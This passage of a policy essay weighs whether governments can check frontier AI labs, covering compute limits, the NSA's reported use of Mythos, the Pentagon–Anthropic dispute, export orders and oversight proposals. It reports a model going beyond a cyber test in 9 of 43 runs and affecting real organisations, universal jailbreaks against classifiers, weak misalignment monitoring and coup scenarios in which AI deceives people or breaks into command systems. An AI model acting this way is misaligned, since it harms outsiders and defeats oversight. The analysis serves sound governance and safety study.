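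Chips may be a stronger limit. In Cotra's simple model, a hundred times as much research labour makes research only ten times as fast if the number of chips for experiments stays fixed. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though its analysis of bottlenecks is among the parts Anthropic redacted. Labs are also buying more chips. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion and expects the company to need more.

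Progress could also slow. In one of the trends in *METR Time Horizons*, the doubling time returns to seven months by the end of 2026, which would reduce the ratio for a six-month delay from 3.3 to 1.8. If models stopped improving, the government would catch up as soon as it installed the last checkpoint. A lab's lead may therefore not be permanent, but a temporary lead may be enough for someone who wants to seize power. At the uplift of 1,700 in the AI Futures forecast, a week of software research would equal about 33 years of the same work without AI. A lab insider could do so much in that week that it might not matter if the government caught up two months later.

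Same-day access to every checkpoint would deal with the delay more directly, provided the agency could also run each one the same day. With *L* at zero, the ratio is 1 however fast the models improve. But only the lab would be using the model to build a better one, so the government would stay level only while deliveries continued. If the lab stopped them, the government could keep using its last checkpoint, but with a doubling time of three and a half months, the lab would be ahead by a factor of about 11 after a year.

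## Whether using a model informs a government or strengthens it

If a government stops receiving the model, its loss depends on how its officials were using it. A testing team that has already written up its results loses little at first, but an office that relies on the model to sort intercepted messages needs another way to sort them by the next morning.

### Four effects and how to tell them apart

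Using a model can teach officials what it can do and let them finish work that used to be too slow, expensive or difficult. It may also give them bargaining power over the lab and make them dependent on it. One session can have several of these effects. If a model finds a flaw in a tax office's payment system, officials learn something about the model and also have a flaw to repair.

| Effect | Sign that it has happened | If access ended tomorrow |
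|---|---|---|
| Learning what the model can do | Officials can name a decision they changed because of what they found | They would keep the knowledge, though it would date as newer models appeared |
| Getting new work done | The agency finishes work that its old tools, staff and budget could not have produced in the time | It would keep the finished work, but output would fall back towards the old level |
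| Gaining bargaining power | The lab agrees to something it had refused | The lab would lose money, reputation or political support that it could not quickly replace |
| Depending on the lab | The agency has dropped its older methods, or accepts terms it had rejected | Some jobs would stop until the agency found a substitute |

The last two effects depend on how long each side would need to recover if they stopped working together. The side that would recover sooner has more bargaining power. For example, an agency that could switch to another company's model in a week can press for better terms from a lab that would need a year to replace the contract.

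### What government testers have learned

Much of the evidence that using a model mainly informs a government comes from CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, whose job is to find out what models can do. In a letter from his office (2026), Republican Senator Ted Budd credited CAISI with publicly comparing Chinese models with American ones and finding serious security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Businesses could then avoid those models. These tests improved the advice CAISI could give, but otherwise added little to what it could do.

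Sometimes the lab gets most of the practical benefit. Charnock and colleagues describe how Anthropic and OpenAI gave both institutes unreleased versions of their classifiers, the filters that screen users' requests and models' responses. Government testers found several ways around them, including "universal jailbreaks", which defeat the safeguards on almost any request. The labs used the findings to strengthen their products. This presumably makes the public safer, but neither government can do more with AI than before.

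Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the British institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had switched off the cyber safeguards and deliberately left internet access on, as was then its standard practice. It learned that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

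The behaviour appeared in nine of 43 runs, or about 21 percent. At that rate, a tester who ran the challenge only three times would have had a roughly even chance of missing it, while 43 runs would almost certainly reveal it. If the behaviour occurred in only 1 percent of runs, 43 runs would miss it about two times in three. A government with few chips can do fewer runs, so it learns less from the same model.

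The institute published its findings on 4 August and no longer leaves internet access on by default, so this case passes the test of a changed decision. It is harder to show that hands-on use changed national policy. Senator Mark Warner cited the American tests of Mythos when he argued for mandatory evaluation before release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026). But Anthropic had also briefed the administration and told the public that the model was dangerous, so officials might have reached the same conclusions without using it.

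### What the NSA reportedly did with Mythos

The NSA is the agency that a model is most likely to have strengthened, because it has plenty of work that a good hacker could help with. Most public information about that work comes from anonymous sources.

In spring 2026 the NSA was testing Mythos on Microsoft software and comparing it with the agency's other tools, according to officials who spoke to Bloomberg (Curry, 2026, *NSA Tests Anthropic's Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws*). The NSA was reportedly impressed by the model's speed and efficiency. The officials did not name any flaws it found, or say whether the agency already knew about them. If it did, the NSA learned how good the model was but gained no new flaws to use.

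Microsoft also had access to Mythos, so it and the NSA could search the same code with the same model. A new flaw is useful to a spy agency only until somebody repairs it. If Microsoft's engineers found the flaw a week after the NSA did, the NSA would keep its advantage only until they fixed it. If the NSA reported the flaw straight away, the gain would be defensive and shared with everyone who uses the software.

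The tests on classified networks are better documented. American intelligence agencies ran Mythos against their own systems, in what security specialists call a red-team exercise. On 11 June, Warner told a Senate hearing that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, citing General Joshua Rudd, who leads the NSA. A more dramatic version of the story soon spread widely, but nobody attacked the networks from outside, and The Next Web found no claim that the exercise compromised any real system.

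Warner's statement is on the record but second-hand. The other main account, which is more cautious, comes from one unnamed official who spoke to the Associated Press. KIRO 7's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* reports that the model identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. Finding a vulnerability is easier than exploiting it, so the two accounts imply quite different levels of danger. The NSA and Anthropic both declined to comment.

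Either way, the exercise made the government stronger only if someone then repaired the networks. Suppose the model finds 1,000 flaws in an afternoon and the staff can repair 20 a week. The repairs take 50 weeks, and until they are finished the agency has a list of flaws that its enemies would want to steal. For most of that year, it knows much more about its weaknesses than before but is only somewhat better protected.

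Using Mythos for cyberattacks would be the clearest case of a model strengthening a government, but it has the weakest public evidence. Semafor reported that the NSA was apparently using the model for offensive purposes, but named no source. The Financial Times also relied on unnamed people for its account of Anthropic's engineers inside the agency. As late as May, Curry found it unclear whether any part of the administration had used Mythos offensively. The reports are plausible, since hacking foreign networks is part of the NSA's job. But an experiment that measures how well a model finds weaknesses in a Chinese network is only a test unless the agency uses a weakness to break in, which would make it an operation.

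For analysts' daily work, by contrast, the source is a named official, but there is little sign yet of results. The NSA collects foreign communications and signals from radar and weapons systems, and the volume has always been a problem. David Imbordino, who heads the agency's cybersecurity directorate, told a conference in September that it was "looking at how to use an AI" to triage far more of this material, according to Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*. He said that in the near future analysts would probably evaluate scattered pieces of information much faster than current methods allow, which can take days or weeks.

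If that works, it may strengthen the agency more than any single hacking tool. An analyst who needs two weeks to check a lead can check about 26 a year. At one day each, they could check more than 200, including many that nobody would have looked at. But Imbordino was mostly describing a plan. The gain would also shrink if each result then waited two weeks for a supervisor to read it.

On the public evidence, the government has certainly learned from Mythos and has probably become somewhat stronger. A firmer judgment is difficult because a spy agency that had gained a great deal from the model would have good reason to keep that secret.

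### Bargaining power and dependence

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that using a model can weaken a government's bargaining position. Early in 2026, according to Axios, the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic insisted on ruling out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon moved to cut the company off. Two sources then told Axios that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was using Anthropic's Mythos anyway, and one said its use was spreading.

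The spy agencies' draft contract with Anthropic left out that right anyway. Accepting terms their own department had rejected suggests dependence, though the agencies may never have cared much about the disputed uses. Either way, there is little evidence that the NSA won any concession from Anthropic by using the model.

Britain's institute may have gained some influence by publishing its findings. In October, Anthropic answered the August report with its own investigation of the nine runs, published alongside an independent report. A lab has to take a tester seriously if customers and politicians will read the results. That influence comes from the right to publish as much as from access to the model, and a tester who must keep every finding secret doesn't have that influence.

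How much the NSA depends on Mythos is uncertain. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and leaders wrote to the administration in June to oppose its restrictions on Anthropic's newest models. KIRO 7 reported that they called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks", and that many of them regularly used other models for the same work. If they are right, the agency could switch without losing much. But they had a reason to play down the model's uniqueness, because it is harder to justify restricting a model that is no better than others. DiMolfetta reported that parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 that month. A list of the jobs that stopped, and how long each took to resume, would be better evidence of the agency's dependence than expert opinion.

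### What documents reveal that use does not

A government worried about lab insiders needs to know what those insiders are doing, and it can't learn that by using their model. An official who spends all day with Mythos learns how well it writes code or breaks into networks, but not who else has it, how many copies they run, or whether anyone checks what those copies are for.

Charnock and colleagues propose that labs disclose this kind of information about models they use for important internal work, such as doing AI research and writing training data. They sort the disclosures into capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. A lab would report, for example, how long its models work without human steering and how much of its training code a human expert reviews. It would also state which internal uses it forbids, roughly how many employees have access, and how senior they are.

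One of the proposed figures is the share of a lab's inference compute that goes to internal work. Suppose a lab can run a million copies of its model and raises that share from 10 to 40 percent. The number of copies doing internal work would rise from 100,000 to 400,000, and their output would double under the earlier formula with an exponent of 0.5. An agency using the same model would not notice the change unless the lab disclosed the figure in a confidential report.

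Labs have reasons to object, since the figures could show competitors that a big training run is under way, and news that one lab had moved its chips to internal work might push others to do the same. Charnock and colleagues would therefore publish only summaries and send the details to regulators or trusted outsiders. To limit the burden, labs could report benchmark scores at every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. If abilities double every three months, then by the end of that period the last report could describe a model half as capable as the one in use.

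A government can also learn from documents about a model it is not allowed to use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers an internal model, "Model 2", as well as Mythos 5. Model 2 was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5, and nobody outside the company could have discovered that by testing Mythos 5.

Public reports may still leave out information the lab has. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR examined the company's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals nobody had intended. They worked only from the internal version of the August report, which contained examples missing from the public version. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their best guess was still that the risk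 was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

Learning this did not require access to a model. A government could have had Mythos 5 on its own servers, without safeguards, and still have believed that Anthropic's monitoring was as good as the public report suggested. For a government that fears misuse by insiders, weak monitoring may be the more important fact, because the systems that monitor for a misbehaving model may also be the most likely to catch a misbehaving employee.

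Two other cases support this. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February edition, found that a claim about what Claude could do rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR could have tested the claim by running the model, but that would not have shown how little evidence the company had for it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the August report put the central estimate of how much AI speeds up research just below a factor of two and called it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. The public version simply put it below two, so a minister who read only that version would have felt safer than the company did.

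But the lab writes the documents, and it can only describe what it has noticed and is willing to admit. Insiders who planned to misuse a model would be unlikely to disclose it in a quarterly report. The British test shows the value of hands-on testing, since it exposed behaviour in Mythos 5 that affected outsiders. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR went further, spending three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring and securing AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. He probably would not have found them by reading a description of the systems or by using Claude for a month.

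Private evaluators now get both kinds of access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their best internal models and non-public information. In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team "employee-like access". Its stated aim, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), is to close the gap between what evaluators and a company understand about the company's systems. No testing agreement with the US government has publicly promised that much. A government that could have only one kind of access would do better to ask for the model if it wanted to repair its networks, and for documents and a right of inspection if it wanted to know what the lab was doing.

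### Why findings may not reach the people who decide

The officials who test a model are rarely the ones who make policy about it. On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI because of national security concerns. In a letter dated 26 June, Budd referred to reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models, and asked the administration to let it publish "to the extent possible".

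Budd argued mostly that open results help developers and outside scientists and keep American firms ahead. Openness may matter just as much inside government. Every legislator, state governor and water company can read an evaluation as soon as it is published, but a classified one reaches only people with the right clearance who know that it exists and have a reason to ask for it. The June executive order also lets the NSA's director decide when to share the results of its classified tests with developers and researchers.

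A government has good reasons for secrecy, since a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help the next attacker, and a lab may show testers more if it trusts them to keep quiet. But the government can withhold the method and still publish its conclusions. In its November assessment of Anthropic, METR was able to state its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on evidence that Anthropic had redacted. It also included a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can't check the hidden evidence, but they know that it exists and how much the conclusions rely on it.

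Findings can also change as they are passed up to decision-makers. Warner was repeating what a general had told him about other people's work, and his version was more alarming than the one the unnamed official gave the press. Without Rudd's original words, it is impossible to tell whether Warner overstated the result or the official played it down. A senator on the banking committee might vote for emergency powers after hearing only Warner's account, but might see a routine security test after hearing only the official's.

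Good information about a model can reach a government's leaders without determining what they decide. The Pentagon's leaders called Anthropic a supply chain risk while the NSA, an agency under them, was using its best model. They may not have known how useful the NSA found it, or they may have known and cared more about the contract dispute. Britain's arrangement is simpler in one respect. The NSA's British counterparts have said they get Mythos through the AI Security Institute, so the people who test the model and the people who use it at least have a reason to talk to each other.

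### When information becomes power

Suppose government testers discover that an unreleased model can break into the control systems of most water companies. That knowledge could save lives, but the testers can't repair the systems themselves. Someone needs the authority to make the companies act or make the lab delay the release. CAISI has no such authority, and the June order gives the government no power to block a launch. The NSA can repair its own classified networks, but if it finds the same flaw in Microsoft's software, it has to persuade Microsoft to fix it.

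Officials also need enough time to act. A warning is fully useful only if

time to test + time to decide + time to act < time until the danger arrives

If testing takes two weeks, agreeing on a response takes two more and repairs take eight, the government needs 12 weeks. If the lab releases the model after 30 days, the water companies are exposed for nearly eight weeks. A better model might cut the testing to an afternoon, but that would save only about two weeks. Keeping the model off the market would give the government more time, though perhaps not much, since Semafor put the best open models less than a year behind the frontier.

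A plan made in advance shortens the middle step. The government could decide now what result would trigger a warning, who would call the water companies, and who would pay for emergency repairs. Without such a plan, officials may spend the two weeks working out who should handle the testers' report. The plan also has to cover findings about the lab itself. If an evaluator discovered that a few executives were running thousands of copies of the model on a project hidden from their own board, knowing about it would not stop them. The evaluator would have to reach someone able and willing to send investigators into the building or get a court to freeze the project.

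## Powers a government has that a lab lacks

The law authorises officials to send investigators into a lab or freeze its projects, and having a model does not confer that authority. The fourth premise of the argument for equality, that two parties with the same capacity from AI have equal power, ignores this authority. A government with exactly the lab's model, chips and staff would also have courts, police and an army. In 2026 the American government used some of the powers that labs lack against labs whose models were far better than anything it could have built itself.

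| Power | What it lets a government do | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Law and courts | Forbid a use of AI, demand records, freeze a project | A statute or a judge, and often months of argument |
| Police | Search offices, seize computers, arrest executives | Evidence of a crime |
| Armed forces | Occupy or destroy a data centre | Soldiers who follow the order |
| Taxation | Pay for chips and staff without having to make a profit | Approval from the legislature |
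| Purchasing | Drop a lab, and press its business partners to do the same | Another supplier |
| Export control | Decide which people may use a model | A lab that obeys, or a way to check |
| Secret data | Spot a plot in intercepted messages, or use AI on records no lab has | Somebody who looks in the right place |

The power to tax is a huge advantage in theory, but the spy agencies still needed Congress to approve the $9 billion for their chips. Governments also have secret data, an advantage that is easier to overlook. An agency can search intercepted phone calls that a lab doesn't have, even if the lab's model might be better at finding patterns in them.

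### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 Anthropic supplied the Pentagon with Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. The terms allowed offensive hacking and foreign intelligence analysis but barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human control. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked the model, or alter the model or shut it down after delivery.

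In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, gave Dario Amodei three days to agree. If he refused, the Pentagon would declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that lets it exclude a company's products from its systems. Or it might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires. Judge Lin, who heard the California case, later pointed out that it was hard to reconcile treating the company as a danger to national security with treating it as essential to national security.

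Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and other agencies that relied on it six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth barred all military contractors and suppliers from doing any business with the company. The government's personnel office blocked Claude immediately, and the Treasury removed it within about a week.

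The Pentagon hurt Anthropic badly, but the company never accepted the clause. There is no public sign that officials tried to use the Defense Production Act, so it is unknown whether Anthropic's staff would have done good work under compulsion. The Pentagon got what it wanted through deals with other AI companies. In *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, Toh and Mullins (2026) write that these deals appear to give the Pentagon more control over how it uses the companies' models.

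The effect on those other companies may matter more than the effect on Anthropic. Lin concluded that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic". Judge Henderson, dissenting in a second case in Washington, warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the company challenged each label in a different court. The law in the California case defines such a risk as the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system. On 27 August Lin ruled that Anthropic did not fit that definition. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process.

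The other law, from 2018, is broader. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the second label by two votes to one. Judge Katsas wrote that the government "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it doing military work (quoted in Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority did not think Anthropic had bad motives. It held that the 2018 law does not require any, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

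Anthropic told the court that it had no "kill switch". The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't use AI systems that stay "trapped in amber". This fits Lin's finding that Anthropic has no control over a model it has delivered. A lab loses control of each copy once it delivers it, but regains influence when the customer needs a new version.

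On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Its petition argues that the ruling gives the head of the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The second label remains in force unless a court overturns it.

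### Seven months to replace Claude

The Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude, and the deadline passed in early September. Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models by 10 September and that the rest was due to follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he called the change "great". He said users of Maven, Palantir's targeting and command system, preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either.

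Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic, so he had a reason not to call the switch a failure. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said in October that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude without any operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*), but Palantir sells the system in question. Toh and Mullins doubt that the Pentagon has found an adequate replacement and say it is still struggling to remove Claude from critical systems. However, the news reports they link to for the second claim date from March, when the work had barely begun. The Pentagon has probably replaced Claude by now, though outsiders can't measure how much it lost by switching.

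One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the difference on the government's tools, which could not run agents or read an inbox, rather than on the loss of Claude.

Michael also admitted that relying on a single model had been a mistake, regardless of who was right in the dispute. The Pentagon could punish Anthropic because OpenAI, Google and xAI sold similar models. If only one lab could have done a job the military urgently needed, a seven-month gap might have been intolerable, and Hegseth would have found it much harder to threaten that lab.

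The government's response to Mythos gives some idea of how that might happen. On 17 April, seven weeks after Trump told every agency to stop using Anthropic's products, Amodei discussed "opportunities for collaboration" on Mythos with senior White House officials. According to news reports from around that time, which the California court cites, the NSA and NASA were beginning to deploy it. The officials may have wanted the meeting mainly because Anthropic had warned them that the model was dangerous. Either way, Mythos got Anthropic a hearing that its arguments about surveillance had not.

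### The letter that took two models offline

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a US government directive to limit its most powerful models to American nationals. *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the directive covered the company's own employees, many of them foreign. The letter came from the Commerce Department and applied to foreigners "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic could not immediately separate foreign users from American ones, and within a day it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all its customers.

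An export rule can apply inside an office in San Francisco because American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, called a "deemed export", even if the technology never leaves the country. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that deemed exports can include indirect use, such as when an internal tool or AI agent automatically sends a foreign employee's request to a controlled model.

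The directive therefore affected internal deployment, and Outlook Business cites reports that some Anthropic employees lost access. But there is no public indication that it stopped American staff from using the models for the company's own work. This is a serious gap if the worry is lab insiders. If a few American executives had been planning to misuse Mythos 5, they would have kept the model while their foreign colleagues, some of whom might have noticed the plan, lost it.

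One department's order about foreign nationals also took the model away from parts of the NSA, which belongs to a different department. Two people familiar with the matter told DiMolfetta that some analysts had lost access, though the agency might still be able to use earlier versions. According to an official cited by a journalist at The Economist, the agency's red teams, which test its own networks, lost Mythos because their authority to use it came through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme. The NSA's loss of access was apparently a side effect of the order, and nothing suggests that anyone in the administration wanted it.

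On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5, which Anthropic had described as the safer of the two, remained unavailable. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that its work on the government's concerns had "yielded significant progress" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*).

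Here the government made Anthropic comply in about a day. The outcome probably differed from the Pentagon dispute because the two demands required different things. A company can obey an order to stop selling a product by switching it off, and officials can easily check that it has. It is much harder to force a company to keep building a product for a purpose it objects to, because the government needs the company's staff to do the work well.

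The speed of the order is not evidence of whether it was right. Anthropic argued that the concern came from a narrow and disputed "jailbreak". Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who now works for an AI security company, reviewed an analysis of research on Fable and found no risks beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", in a statement quoted by EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). Such a process would have caught some errors, but it would have taken longer than the Friday evening order did.

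### The White House's say over new customers

Less than two weeks after the directive, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. This was the first time the American government had asked a company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model. OpenAI agreed and began with roughly 20 customers, but said publicly that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

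No statute gave the White House this power. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, complained to O'Brien that there was "No law. No process. No oversight." A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before a rival's products disappeared, so that event may not explain why the company gave in. The restriction was also a small concession, since Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expected it to last only a couple of weeks, and the public got the model in July.

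By mid-July the arrangement looked more permanent. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI needed White House approval for the partners in their early-access programmes, Glasswing and Daybreak. Its source is a CNBC report that relied on two unnamed people. The government handled the approvals through a programme called Gold Eagle. The White House described participation as voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

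A government that controls which customers a lab can serve has power over the lab's income, and it may keep a dangerous model from criminals. But this control could easily backfire as protection against lab insiders. OpenAI's staff had GPT-5.6 throughout, so each customer the government turned away meant one fewer outsider with the same abilities as the staff. The government had previewed the model and was not left behind, but a hospital or state election office that wanted to use it to check its own network had to wait.

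### What these powers need in order to work

In all these cases the government knew what the lab had built or refused to do. Amodei published his refusal. Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic had announced Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and OpenAI had shown the White House what GPT-5.6 could do. Insiders who meant to seize power would hide their plans and perhaps their best model, and a government cannot use its powers against a plan or model it doesn't know about.

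Having many powers helps a government little if officials can't use any of them until they discover a plot. Suppose a government has five ways to stop a plot inside a lab, and once officials know about it, each has an independent 60 percent chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.4^5, or about 99 percent. If officials have only a 30 percent chance of finding out in time, the overall chance of stopping the plot falls to about 30 percent. Five more such powers would barely raise that figure, but doubling the chance of finding out in time would raise it to about 60 percent.

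These powers also depend on people who carry out orders. On 12 June, Anthropic's own staff turned the models off. If a lab's leaders had ignored the letter, the government would have needed people to find the right data centres, many of which belong to other companies, and cut off the model without cutting off everyone else. People given such an order might hesitate. In Forethought's coup scenarios, a small group with far better AI could also deceive them, win them over or break into the systems that carry their orders.

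The remaining problem is delay, which matters more the faster AI works. A response within a day is extremely fast for a government, but GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours to break into the hardest British test network, so an attacker could be inside a similar network before the letter was finished. A day's delay would hardly matter for a lead in research at present, but it could if research sped up as much as the AI Futures model forecasts.

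A plot to take over a country also becomes harder to hide as it succeeds, because anyone who wants to run a country eventually has to give orders openly. A lab's chips sit in large buildings that need a lot of electricity, and soldiers could occupy those buildings or cut the power. The plotters would have to win before they were noticed, or make sure that nobody armed was willing to act against them. Either is much harder than building a good model, which is the best reason to think that a government with somewhat worse AI could still stop a lab.

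### The danger of a government with too much AI

A government that keeps all these powers and also gets the lab's best model may be more dangerous than the lab. Trump's February order is evidence for this. Agencies began to obey it within hours, but Lin's final ruling that it was illegal came exactly six months later. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Pentagon's other label while the case continued. It weighed the "financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. Judges are often reluctant to interfere during a war, which is also when a government has most reason to use its AI.

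A government with a frontier model could carry out surveillance on a scale that neither a lab nor a government without the model could match. If it ran 10,000 copies and each read one person's file a minute, together they would read 14.4 million files a day, enough to get through a file on every American in less than a month. A lab could run the copies but has no tax records, intercepted messages or prosecutors, while a government without the model has far too few people to read the records it holds.

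Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* (2026) argues that the need for staff has been a check on governments, because officials and soldiers can refuse an order or carry it out slowly. In South Korea in 2024, several commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis, which probably prevented something worse. AI systems that replace such people might obey such orders. Making AI more obedient would not help, because a perfectly obedient system would also serve a leader staging a coup. Forethought considers this risk about as important as the risk of AI systems pursuing goals nobody intended, and says far fewer people work on it.

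The paper accepts that companies also lose a check when AI replaces their staff, but it treats governments as a special case because of their size and their monopoly on legitimate violence. Labs also can't easily monitor what a government does with their models, since contracts often forbid them to keep its data.

Equal access requires that the lab cannot watch or stop the government's use. This independence protects the government from the lab's executives, but it also removes one of the few outsiders who might notice if the government used the model against its own citizens. Claude Gov already gave the Pentagon much of this independence, and Anthropic's two remaining restrictions depended on the Pentagon keeping its word.

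Giving the lab a veto would be a poor solution, because nobody elected it. Forethought would instead strengthen legislatures, courts and auditors, which have a public duty to check the executive but often lack both access to its AI and people who understand it. Its main proposals for the United States include:

- Agencies would log all their use of AI and keep the logs as federal records. Software would flag suspicious behaviour to a court or a congressional committee.
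- Whistleblowers in national security agencies could take their concerns to Congress, and its audit office would get more capacity to examine AI in secret programmes.
- Legislators and judges would get training, technical staff and AI tools of their own.
- The law would limit how much autonomous force one person can command, and might require several people to approve its use.
- AI systems in government would refuse to help overthrow the constitutional order. A more ambitious version would train them to follow the law even when an official tells them not to.

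The logs of how an agency uses the model look like the most valuable of these. A committee that had the same model as the NSA but not the NSA's logs could write better questions and still get no answers. With the logs, it could have its own copies of the model read millions of entries that its staff would never reach. The committee would need to control those copies itself, or the agency under investigation could switch them off.

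Training models to follow the law is harder to assess. In 2026 two federal courts, applying similar laws to largely the same facts, disagreed about whether the government had the power to label Anthropic. A model asked on 27 February to help carry out Hegseth's order would have had neither ruling to go by. The case for refusing to help soldiers close a parliament is much clearer, and Forethought proposes starting with a small set of such limits that has broad public support.

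Congress has to pass defence and intelligence bills every year, and Forethought sees them as the most realistic way to get rules adopted. It also expects more interest in oversight when the opposition controls Congress, which became more likely after the Democrats' victory in November's midterm elections. But a committee chair from the president's own party may be reluctant to investigate him, and a crisis could lead to emergency powers sooner than to new limits.

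Forethought concedes that some of its rules would slow the government's adoption of AI, and that protecting a democracy from its own government is pointless if a foreign government defeats it. It therefore prefers safeguards that reduce capability only slightly. Logging probably qualifies, since software can do it in the background. Requiring three people to approve an autonomous attack reduces capability more, especially if the enemy requires only one.

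## How close to equal a counterweight must be

A government that accepts such limits gets a little less out of its AI than lab insiders who ignore them do. How much that matters depends on what the government has to achieve. Insiders who want to seize power must defeat the government, which only has to stay in charge. It may be able to do that with fewer copies, an older model and less practised staff.

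### Enough to stop an attempt

A counterweight, meaning an actor strong enough to stop or deter another from seizing power, can be less powerful than the plotters. It has to detect an attempt in time, resist until help arrives, and outlast the attempt, so that courts, ministries and the army still function afterwards. Makers of safes similarly rate them by how many minutes they withstand a burglar's tools, because a safe only needs to hold until somebody comes.

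Deterrence requires even less. If plotters would gain *G* by succeeding and lose *L* by failing, an attempt is worth making only if their chance of success is above *L*/(*G* + *L*). They need better than even odds if *L* equals *G*, and better than an 80 percent chance if *L* is four times *G*. Forethought suspects that many potential plotters would act only if they had an easy chance, and such people are fairly easy to deter. The formula is of little use for predicting what someone will do if they believe that only they can save the country.

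A government that aims for "enough" AI to survive an attack will find it hard to know when it has enough. It can check whether it has the same model as a lab, but the amount of AI it needs changes with every new model. The best test is probably an exercise in which the attackers use the lab's newest model and the defenders use whatever the government actually has installed.

### A cyberattack on state systems

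On a single network, defence takes more work than attack, because an intruder needs only one usable flaw while the defenders have to repair nearly all of them. If a network has 1,000 flaws and the defenders repair 99 percent, ten remain. An attacker with a 10 percent chance of finding each of those has a 65 percent chance (1 − 0.9^10) of finding at least one. Repairing 99.9 percent would leave one flaw and cut the attacker's chance to 10 percent, but the last few flaws are usually the hardest to find.

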